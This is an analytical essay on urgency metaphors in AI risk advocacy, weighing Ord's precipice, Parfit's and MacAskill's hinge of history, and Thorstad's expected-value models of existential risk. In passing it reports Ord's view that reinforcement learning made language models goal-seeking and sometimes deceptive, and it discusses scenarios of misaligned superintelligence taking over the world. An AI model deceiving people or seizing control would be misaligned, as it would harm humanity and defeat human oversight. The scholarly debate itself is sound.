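# Metaphors of urgency in AI risk advocacy: the precipice, the hinge of history, the asteroid, the arms race and the crash programme

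## What an urgent metaphor claims, and how to test it

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people who want to build it before anyone else does, describe its stakes and timing through a few recurring images. They say that humanity walks along a precipice or lives at the hinge of history, that AI is an asteroid on course for Earth, that the United States and China are in an arms race, or that a government should launch a new Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme for safety. In each of these metaphors, the speaker describes one thing, called the target, through another, called the source. The target here is AI and the period in which people develop it. When the speaker spells the comparison out, people usually call it an analogy.

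The speakers share some vocabulary. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior fit what people intend.

The asteroid, the arms race and the precipice all present AI as urgent, but they lead to different advice. Someone who pictures an asteroid will want telescopes, an arrival date and a way to deflect it, and will expect every country to cooperate, since nobody gains from the impact. Someone who pictures an arms race will want to build faster than the rival and guard the results, or else negotiate a treaty. Someone who pictures a walk along a precipice will want to slow down and watch the ground until the path widens. A government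 that slows down for this reason does what someone who pictures an arms race warns against.

Daniel Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson to explain how a comparison produces such advice. A metaphor maps a familiar domain, along with its logic, onto an unfamiliar one. People who treat argument as war speak of shooting down a point, defending a position and winning. Lakoff and Johnson call the resulting inferences entailments, though "implications" is a plainer word. An implication of an AI metaphor is a conclusion about AI that a reader carries over from the familiar domain, whether or not the speaker argued for it.

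A metaphor's implications are easy to miss because they are unstated. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of research from late 2025, includes a remark by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, on a headline in which the head of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether guardrails would help if the path is dangerous, or whether we should take a different one. Guardrails suit a good road through dangerous country, but if the road itself leads somewhere bad, the driver should turn round. The headline doesn't make clear which the speaker meant.

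Written out as an argument, an analogy has its weak point in a predictable place. The forum post *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the form, with cigarettes as the example:

- B ⇒ C: cigarettes call for government regulation.
- A ~ B: AI is sufficiently like cigarettes in the relevant ways (it might do more harm than good).
- ∴ A ⇒ C: AI calls for government regulation.

The argument depends on the middle line. Because "relevant" has to mean relevant to C, the same comparison can be fair for one conclusion and worthless for another. Comparing AI to an asteroid may reasonably support the view that a small chance of extinction deserves serious money, but it is poor support for the view that experts can calculate the day it will happen.

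### Stakes, time and timing

Urgent language usually combines three claims: that a great deal could be lost, with a probability worth worrying about; that the event will come soon; and that acting now does more good than acting later. People treat these as one claim because all three are true in the emergencies they know best, such as a fire or a heart attack. But they aren't always true together. When a tax return is due at midnight, there is little time, but little is at stake. When a large asteroid is an hour from impact, the stakes are enormous and time is very short, but it is too late to do anything useful.

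A case where the stakes are high but there is still time is more instructive. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who later wrote *The Precipice*, considered one in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. In a recent survey of experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so Ord assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He argued that people are nearsighted about distant threats. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, which is a reason to wait. Other work benefits from an early start, such as correcting a mistaken course, acquiring skills, and recruiting people who will recruit others. Research whose stages must be done in sequence may also benefit, though Ord was least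 sure of this.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He did not derive these figures from a model, and he said that quantitative models might help. His reasoning does not depend on the figures. The same belief about the stakes led him to recommend patience with specific research and haste with work on growth or direction.

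Less time remains now, though nobody knows how much. In 2026 Ord put his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 per cent range running from three years to a hundred. Transformative AI is roughly AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ord counts a system as transformative if it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world were it misaligned. He also told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. With a range that wide, "time is short" is a claim about probability, which lowers the expected value of slow projects but doesn't rule them out. Ord estimates, for example, that a book takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value.

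However, if transformative AI comes early, people will be least prepared for it, so work aimed at an early arrival may matter more than its probability alone suggests. Ord accepts this as a reason to hedge, and thinks governments hedge far too little. He also warns governments against treating uncertainty as permission to plan for whichever date they find convenient.

Scholars of international relations have studied a related set of claims, which they call securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* describes a political actor who presents something as an urgent, existential threat to what a community values, and so gains licence to bypass established rules. That licence does not follow from claims about AI alone, since someone could accept the highest estimates of the danger and the earliest dates and still want a legislature to vote on the response.

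### How metaphors for AI reach policy

Whether the choice of image matters in practice is partly a historical question, and Matthijs Maas has assembled much of the history. In 2023 he collected 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by what they emphasise:

- what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick);
- how it works (an evolutionary process, a "stochastic parrot");
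- how people stand towards it (a tool, a slave, a child of the mind);
- what it is for (a weapon, the new electricity);
- what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk).

An official who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, while one who thinks of it as a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, will think about geopolitics and proliferation.

Maas traces the influence of metaphors through five stages of policy: the invention of a technology, the academic study of its effects, the choice of which effects get onto the agenda, the framing of the options, and legislation and the courts. In one of his cases, the phrase "computer on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In another, the US military treated the internet for over a decade as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land,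 sea, air and space, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command. One case still open is whether American judges will liken a chatbot to a search engine, in which case its maker may have some protection from liability for its output, or treat it as a content provider in its own right, in which case the maker may have none.

In several of these cases, a sceptic can say that the interests came before the metaphor. The military, for example, had its own reasons to want a cyber command. Case histories cannot avoid this problem, but psychologists have run experiments on metaphor that do.

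Nearly all the entries in Maas's list describe AI as a kind of thing. The list omits the precipice, the hinge and the crash programme, which describe a situation with a before and an after. *Metaphors for AI* found no academic analysis centred on the metaphors of AI safety. An image which implies that the danger will pass, or that whoever moves fastest wins, makes a definite claim that may be false. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more tenuous or less suited to a purpose. That seems fair for "AI is a brain", but it is too lenient for images that make such claims.

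### The case against AI risk analogies

Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) criticises the practice much more harshly. It lists ten comparisons from the debate, including a superior alien species that comes to serve us, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. Barnett complains that audiences consistently mistake such comparisons for arguments, and that speakers often intend them to. He says the comparisons give audiences the impression of a worked-out model of how AI will behave, when no such model exists.

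He allows analogies three uses. The first two are to explain an unfamiliar concept and to put a picture in someone's head. An analogy can do both well, though it is generally a bad argument. The third is to serve as one case from a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens (the base rate). An analogy used this way can count as evidence, but only weak evidence until someone has searched for all the relevant cases without favouring those that suit the picture. For example, anyone who uses the success of the Manhattan Project to argue for a similar effort on AI would also have to count the crash programmes that failed.

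Barnett's sharpest charge is that the metaphors are chosen selectively. On a podcast, Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-treated creature *can* turn on the people who raised it, but to show that an AI is *likely* to, Cotra would need a reason for choosing that animal other than the alarming picture.

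In a comment on Barnett's post, David Manheim objected that Barnett's alternative was no better. Barnett had called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim replied that, without an explicit model, this was reasoning by analogy with extra steps, since even "straightforward" borrows from the idea of moving in a straight line. Barnett's sketch of the future partly supports this objection. It has AIs "born directly into our society", which sounds like a description of children, though Barnett did label the passage an evocation and not an argument.

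Chris Leong's reply was more practical. He argued that most people need something concrete, so a side that gives up analogies will lose the public. He suggested presenting an analogy alongside a plausible rival and explaining why the first fits better, or where AI lies between the two. He thought the podcast had done roughly this, since the host, Robert Wiblin, had raised the picture of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that most intelligent optimists do not think of AI that way. His answer adds a useful condition to Leong's rule, because pairing guards against selective choice of analogies only if people on the other side would recognise the rival image as theirs.

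Barnett returned to the subject with two co-founders of the company Mechanize, who write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence. In one parable, dragons will roast the people who enslaved them once they are grown, however slowly they grew up. The three reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would make them safer. But they also use comparisons freely. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be a poisoner, they argue, but nobody believes it without evidence. They also say that Microsoft is neither easy to shut off nor able to conquer the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and correct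 faults. The Microsoft comparison is better than the dragons because one can directly dispute whether that middle stage will last long enough and whether the faults will show.

Barnett's list of three uses is also incomplete. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars often learn from the points where the two cases differ. For instance, inspectors can monitor uranium more easily than software, and a reader who works out why learns something about AI. The nuclear case also supplies a vocabulary for rivalry between states, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once discussed similar ones. These are good uses in scholarship, where there is room to explain the differences, but a slogan in a speech leaves those differences out.

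### Five questions for every image

Maas ends his review with questions for judging any metaphor for AI: which features it emphasizes, which it hides, what other metaphors could have been used, and what it implies for regulation. Judging metaphors of urgency requires more specific questions.

1. *Does it set a date?* An asteroid has an arrival time that astronomers can work out. A precipice has none, and a walker may fall at the next step or never. A reader who takes a date from the image, when the evidence supports only a wide range, will plan for the wrong year.

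2. *Does the danger come from outside, or from what people build?* Nobody can ask an asteroid to stop. People can decide not to build a machine, or to build a different one, and an image of an approaching object tends to hide that option.

3. *Is there an end point after which things are safe?* People will accept heavy costs for a short emergency. If the danger has no end, the same costs become permanent, and so do any powers that someone took on in order to meet it.

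4. *Does speed help or harm?* The answer depends on what goes faster. Quick work on alignment and quick work on raw capability may have opposite effects, and the word "race" covers both. Stone, citing earlier work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the race as his example of a metaphor that stresses speed at the expense of safety.

5. *Who is supposed to act?* An asteroid is a job for space agencies, and an arms race for national governments and the companies they favour. "Humanity", on its precipice, has no government that could give the order to slow down. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a manifesto from each of three camps and found that each looks to someone different. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants states to halt or strictly control development together.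 The investor Marc Andreessen wants entrepreneurs to build and regulators to get out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose concern is present harm, looks to the communities that AI affects, and they may refuse a system outright. One text per camp is a thin sample, and the paper's broader claim, that all three stories treat AI's course as already settled, sits badly with a group that insists on the right to refuse. The three manifestos do show how little agreement there is about who "we" are.

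## The precipice: a dangerous stretch with safety beyond it

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) pictures human history as a journey through a wilderness. In the middle of the twentieth century, the travellers came through a high mountain pass and found that the only way forward was a narrow, crumbling ledge along a cliff. If they fall, they lose everything, and they cannot tell how likely a fall is. Ord calls the period on the ledge "the Precipice", as a name for an era like the Enlightenment, and expects it to end within a few centuries.

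Ord dates the start of the precipice to the first atomic bomb. Before 1945 the worst threats to the species as a whole came from nature, and they cannot have been very large, since humanity had survived some 2,000 centuries of them. Since then, people's power to destroy themselves has grown, and Ord thinks their wisdom has hardly kept up. The astronomer Carl Sagan held a similar view. He wrote that civilisations that master science enter a "time of perils", which some get through by learning to limit what they do, while others perish.

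People who use Sagan's phrase today usually mean that existential risk is high now and that, if humanity survives, it will soon fall to a very low level for good. Whether this is also an unusually influential time, as Derek Parfit suggested and William MacAskill doubts, is a separate question. People can look for evidence of high risk now by inspecting arsenals, laboratories and AI systems, but the lasting fall in risk is a forecast about future centuries. A reader of Ord's image may accept that forecast without noticing, because a ledge that leads onward implies a far end. The word "precipice" alone doesn't imply one, and "Racing to the Precipice", an older mathematical model of competing AI teams, uses it simply for the drop.

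### Ord's estimates in 2020, and since

Ord put numbers on the danger because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent. For the century ahead his estimates of existential catastrophe were roughly these:

- all natural causes together: 1 in 10,000
- nuclear war: 1 in 1,000
- climate change: 1 in 1,000
- engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen: 1 in 30
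- AI whose goals conflict with human interests: 1 in 10
- everything together: 1 in 6

He guessed that the risk over the whole twentieth century, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, was 1 in 100. He put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at 10 to 50 per cent, but warned against treating that as the chance of losing civilisation, because many people might survive such a war and rebuild.

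AI makes up more than half of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future because of their greater mental abilities. A system that outdid people at almost every task would take that advantage away. In a 2016 survey, more than 300 machine-learning researchers on average gave such a system an even chance of arriving by 2061. Ord added that the people working directly on alignment had found it harder than outsiders might expect and were among the most worried.

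The figure of one in ten can't be calculated from any of this. In a talk in London in 2019, before the book came out, Ord said that he did not expect every reader to reach his probabilities from the evidence he presents. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that treating such thin evidence more sceptically might turn one in six into one in 1,000. There is no series of similar past cases that could settle the disagreement.

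In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed the four risks he considered among the biggest. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its estimate of how strongly the planet warms in response. He judged that nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. He gave no new figure for either risk. Developments on pandemics were mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, but health agencies had performed worse than he expected and governments spent little on preparing for the next outbreak.

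The change in AI was harder to judge. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned by reinforcement, or trial and reward. They were built to beat any opponent and had no knowledge of human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which were not inherently agents and which, he said, had probably been trained on more academic ethics than he had read. The scenario at the centre of his book no longer applied directly, and the problem had become how to get a system to be guided by values it could already describe. But the contest to build AI, once between a few laboratories, was now between the largest companies on Earth.

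Some of that relief did not last. On a November 2025 podcast, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord said that reinforcement learning had given language models goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive behaviour, and that the risk from AI had gone from speculative to serious. But in his 2026 interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he doubted that self-improving AI systems will set off an intelligence explosion. The one-in-six estimate therefore reflects his view in 2020, and his views on its parts have since shifted in different directions.

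### Crossing the ledge, or backing away from it

Fitch began his interview by saying that we usually tell children to stay away from a precipice. Ord answered that he did not think of it as a cliff "that one can and should pull back from". He pictured a uniquely dangerous stretch, with rock rising on one side and a drop on the other. But in the London talk, moments before describing the ledge, he had spoken of how long humanity has left to pull back from the brink. The book contains the same passage, and in its introduction he writes that he believes people can "pull back from the precipice".

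Ord may mean only "reduce the risk" by "pull back", which is the idiom's usual meaning. But the two pictures lead to different advice. Travellers on a crumbling ledge have to keep going, because the rock may give way while they wait, but they should watch their footing, rope themselves together and refuse to be hurried. People at the edge of a cliff should stop and step back, and they may never have a reason to return. Applied to AI, the ledge suggests continuing development with far more effort on alignment and oversight, while the cliff edge suggests a halt, perhaps a permanent one.

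Most of what Ord says elsewhere fits the image of a crossing. He says he is not arguing against technology, and he told Fitch that a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as it now puts into developing them. He also holds that without technology, humanity would eventually die in a natural disaster. But if the risk of such a disaster is about one in 10,000 per century, people could delay a dangerous invention for several centuries with almost no added risk from asteroids and volcanoes, so humanity's need for technology in general is a weak reason to build any particular machine this decade.

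Fitch also distinguished state risks from transition risks in the opening question. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in some situation, such as a world with thousands of nuclear missiles ready to launch, and the remedy is to leave that situation quickly. A transition risk comes from moving into a new situation, such as the arrival of the first AI systems more capable than people, and the remedy is to move carefully. The image of the ledge hides this distinction because every step along a ledge carries both risks. In policy, a slower approach to AI might lower the transition risk while leaving people exposed for longer to engineered pandemics. The length of that extra exposure matters, and Ord's own figures allow a rough estimate of it once it is clear what lies beyond the ledge.

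### Existential security first

In the London talk, Ord set out what he calls a grand strategy for humanity, in three phases. The first is to reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To get there, people have to defuse the particular threats and build norms and institutions that keep new ones from growing. The second phase is the Long Reflection, in which people work out what kind of future would be best. The third is to bring that future about.

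Ord cares more about the order than the details. He thinks that once humanity is safe, it will have all the time it needs to think, so nobody has to settle the deepest questions of ethics before then. "The rest can wait," he writes in the book. The Long Reflection could last for centuries. Ord told Fitch that it would be a public conversation, open to anyone, about questions such as how to govern settlements on other planets, how far people should alter their bodies and minds, and whether humanity should choose one future or let many different ones unfold.

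A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that some moral questions cannot wait until humanity is safe, because the choice of which risks to fight first depends on them. Some philosophers hold that it is bad to create people with miserable lives but not good to create people with happy ones. If they are right, a peaceful extinction might be an improvement. A permanent dystopia would be a disaster on nearly every view, and AI seems to account for an unusually large share of that risk. Ord replies that survival keeps options open, because humanity can still choose extinction later if it becomes convinced that extinction is better. But people in a permanent dystopia could not make that choice, so survivors might reach the far end of the ledge and be locked into something terrible.

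Ord sees a related danger in the pursuit of safety. He told Fitch that institutions built on the rule that humanity must never fail might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way. One of his examples of an existential catastrophe is a world under permanent totalitarian rule. A government that promises existential security therefore has to show that its methods will not cause such a catastrophe.

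He also sets a demanding standard for how low the risk must go. A steady risk of one in a million per century would give humanity about a million centuries on average. He thinks humanity could last even longer if people lowered the risk a little further each century. Much depends on whether people can achieve anything like this, as simple arithmetic shows.

### What a safer century is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses a model devised by Ord to question how much good it does to reduce existential risk. He challenges the claim that this work has astronomical value, far more than relieving poverty today. For the sake of argument, he accepts his opponents' ethics, including the views that future people count fully and that one should maximise expected value. He disputes only what follows from a high estimate of the risk.

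In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and it never changes. The expected value of the future, starting with this century, is then:

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks alone. Every term in the sum contains one factor of (1 − *r*) for getting through this century, because no later century happens otherwise. That factor rises to (1 − *r* + *fr*). The rest of the sum, which is what survival is worth, adds up to *v*/*r*. So the gain is:

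*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The result does not depend on the risk, *r*. When *r* is high, the same proportional cut saves the world more often, but the saved world is less likely to last, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose, for example, that *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, and that people halve this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Survival is worth 5 (this century plus an expected four more), so the extra 0.1 is worth 0.5, or half a century of human life. If *r* were 0.02, halving this century's risk would raise the chance of survival by only 0.01, but survival would be worth 50, so the gain would again be 0.5.

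Half a century of life for everyone on Earth is a great deal, though nowhere near astronomical, and a one in six chance of catastrophe would justify serious effort for the sake of people now alive. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, considers several ways the value could be larger. If value grows as the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5 times the present century's value when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and almost 50,000 times that value when the risk is 0.2 per cent. With no growth in value, cutting the risk in every future century by nine tenths, starting from 20 per cent, gains only 45 times that value. In these cases, believing that the risk is high makes reducing it look less valuable.

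The result changes if there is a time of perils, with *r* at 0.2 this century but 0.001 in every later one. Surviving this century then secures its value plus that of an expected 999 more, so halving this century's risk gains 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is two hundred times as much as before for the same effort. If the danger lasts ten centuries instead of one, the gain drops to about 14, because people who survive this century have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the next nine. The table gives further examples from Thorstad's formula, all for halving a 20 per cent risk this century, with each century worth 1.

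| Centuries of high risk | Gain if later risk is 1 in 100 | Gain if later risk is 1 in 1,000 | Gain if later risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14 | 135 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 15 |

*High risk, low reward* gives the example of someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of death on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow if they survive. That person should spend almost anything on surviving. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

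The case for putting existential risk far above everything else depends heavily on the dangerous stretch being short and the time after it being very safe. Ord argues that the stretch must be short because humanity cannot survive many centuries at a risk of one in six per century. At that rate, its chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16 per cent. But this doesn't show that safety will follow, since an existential catastrophe would also bring the stretch to an end.

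### Does the danger end?

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and thinks it may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither writer says much about why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk by so much. He takes unity as an example. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has a stake in their survival. If all countries acted as one, that stake would cover 20 times as many people. Leaders might then take the danger up to 20 times as seriously, but a risk of one in five would have to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

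A second reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a society grows rich, gains less and less from further consumption, and so shifts its spending towards safety. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available. However, risk in the model comes from consumption, as it does with carbon emissions. The people most worried about extinction are worried about engineered diseases and AI, where the danger grows with technology. The result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country would like others to pay for the whole world's safety.

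The third is settlement of other planets. This would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, which Ord estimates are a tiny part of the risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for many millennia, and the table shows that reaching safety is worth little after a wait that long.

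In 2022 Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis was "probably false". In the later paper he concludes, more cautiously, that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The later conclusion seems better, because weak reasons to expect safety don't show that the hypothesis is false, and he gives no independent evidence that risk will stay high for thousands of years.

Defenders can also reply that a constant risk is a strange assumption, since nobody knows what the risk is and survival is evidence about it. Suppose the risk is either 20 per cent per century for ever or 0.1 per cent per century for ever, with even odds. After ten safe centuries, the odds favour the lower figure by about nine to one. This is a good reason to think that humanity may last a very long time, but it doesn't make halving today's risk more valuable, because the gain is half the value of one century in both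 cases. Today's work has enormous value only if risk is high now and low later in the same world.

A stronger reply is that such a world need not be likely. If there is a one in ten chance that the risk falls to 0.001 after this century, and otherwise it never falls, halving this century's risk still gains about 10. Anyone who relies on this reply needs an argument for the one in ten, since the calculation can be done with any probability.

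Predicting that the danger will end is also different from trying to end it. The calculations so far concern people who make only their own century safer, but Ord's first phase includes building lasting institutions meant to end the dangerous period. Suppose that the risk will otherwise stay at 20 per cent per century for ever, and that a project adds one percentage point to the chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent after this century. That project gains the value of about 8 centuries, sixteen times as much as halving this century's risk alone. Thorstad would ask what institution founded today could matter across so many centuries. That is a hard question for a treaty or a government agency, but some people who work on AI think they have an answer.

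### Aligned AI as the way off the ledge

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, but sets the argument aside as too large for his paper, though it may be the most important reply to him. A report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes a version from the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. One reason he gives is that aligned AI would block misaligned AI and many other threats. He puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50 per cent.

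On this view, AI is both the most dangerous stretch of the path and the way to safety. That would explain how risk could be very high for a short time and then fall very far. Growing wisdom and wealth do not explain this pattern well.

Bernard breaks the full argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable into 18 premises. He thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and says that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1 per cent. He assigns no probabilities to the separate premises, and allows that the argument may not need all of them.

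Many of them have no bearing on whether the ledge ends. They concern such matters as whether animals will have tolerable lives in the far future, whether humanity will meet aliens, and whether one should add up the value of all lives. Five bear directly on safety after aligned AI arrives:

- it is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks;
- it can also stop misaligned AI;
- it stays aligned indefinitely;
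- no malicious person or group ever controls it;
- no unknown danger defeats it.

The number of premises makes a great difference. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the probability that all 18 held would be below 2 per cent, but for these five it would be about a third. The five are not in fact independent, since an AI system able to prevent every engineered pandemic could probably also stop a hostile rival, and this would raise their joint probability. A third would be more than enough for the calculations above, though the 80 per cent is only an illustration, and "indefinitely" is a hard condition to meet.

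Safety may also require large sacrifices. Bernard notes that an AI system might have to stop people from using biological weapons, and that the necessary surveillance could be politically unacceptable. He also asks which freedoms people would have to give up for protection from misaligned AI. A system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe for ever could also keep a tyranny in power for ever, and Ord counts permanent tyranny as a fall from the precipice.

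On Ord's 2020 figures, someone who expects aligned AI to end the danger may still have reason to delay it. His estimates of the existential risks other than AI total about one in 15 for the century, or roughly 0.7 percentage points per decade if they are spread evenly. If aligned AI would remove all of these risks at once, a ten-year delay would add about 0.7 points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to anything below about 9.3 per cent. If aligned AI would not remove the other risks, they would exist with or without the delay, so waiting would add even less. The calculation counts only existential risk, so it leaves out everyone whom an earlier AI system might have cured in those ten years. It also leaves out the chance that a less careful developer would use the time to get ahead.

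## The hinge of history: whether this is the most influential time

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he expressed this idea as a metaphor: "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people would soon be able to transform their descendants as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few more centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

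In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) found no argument for this claim in Parfit's books and only one in a talk Parfit gave at the Oxford Union in 2015. Parfit argued that a single disaster, such as a large asteroid impact, could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger should ease once people have settled elsewhere. He added that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, a civilisation that might fill a galaxy for billions of years depends on what people do before they leave Earth.

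MacAskill and Thorstad both object that a second planet would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, so Parfit's appeal to settling other planets leaves it unclear why the danger should end.

Parfit's hinge lasts for centuries, though the word may also suggest a brief moment when a small push decides everything. A real door is hardest to move when pushed near its hinge. MacAskill set out to define a separate claim, that a small push now would do unusually much good.

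### Influence as the good that a unit of resources can do

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. Investing includes saving money and spending time recruiting more people who want to do good impartially. Under this definition, the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the very most influential (the top million, say) of the astronomical number who will ever live. This is bolder than Parfit's claim, which was about the next few centuries. MacAskill chose the bolder version because it bears on what to do. If the most influential time is a century away, people who care about the far future should save for it.

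Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of human history but had no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but had little influence, because extra food or tools would not have helped them work out what to do.

A time can therefore be dangerous without being influential. Perhaps nobody can reduce the danger, or nobody knows how to. The danger may also stay high for ever, in which case surviving one century gains little, as Thorstad's arithmetic shows. A time can also be influential without being especially dangerous. MacAskill's forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) gives the example of a future auction of other solar systems. If most bidders care little about returns that take thousands of years to arrive, the few who do care could buy an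 enormous share of the future cheaply.

Two views would make the present a hinge in MacAskill's sense. One is the time of perils view, if people can do an unusual amount about the perils. The other is what he calls value lock-in, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They expect someone to build an AI that improves itself, perhaps within days or weeks, until it is more intelligent than all of humanity together. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, would then determine what happens to everything within reach.

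### An unlikely coincidence

MacAskill's first objection is that either view makes the present an extraordinary coincidence. If civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries and nothing marks ours out in advance, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Raising that to even odds would require evidence about 10,000 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, a ratio statisticians call a Bayes factor. By MacAskill's reckoning, a well-run randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments for the hinge are informal and concern future events, and few outside critics have examined them closely.

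In his own calculation, he counts people instead of centuries. He uses the self-sampling assumption, which says one should reason as if one were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance even to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million.

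MacAskill calls the hinge claim "fishy" because it is improbable and there is a ready alternative explanation, which is that the people who believe it have reasoned badly. Improbability alone is not a reason for doubt. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people are right to believe the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, by suit and number, it is much more likely that nobody shuffled them. Believers in the hinge claim could go wrong because events close at hand look larger than distant ones. People who want the world to take extinction seriously also have a motive to think the risk is high, and MacAskill includes himself among them. The philosopher Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged the ruler of Qin to crush the feudal lords because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

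In the 2019 post, MacAskill estimated how strongly the impression of living at the hinge should count as evidence, given that it can be mistaken. If just one of the past hundred centuries would have looked like the hinge to people living in it, then the fact that ours does has a Bayes factor of at most 100. In the example with 10,000 centuries, a factor of 100 raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. He put the chance that the present century is the hinge at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, but said that this figure felt made-up and unstable.

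### Whether early centuries start with better odds

Toby Ord, replying under the post, accepted that no evidence could overcome such a low starting point, but he rejected the starting point. If humanity dies out, or one set of values takes permanent control, no later century can be decisive, so the chance that any given century is decisive should fall over time.

To estimate this chance, Ord used a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives roughly 1 in 2,000. But Ord thought it better to count lives than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance for the coming century to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on a variant of the rule he prefers.

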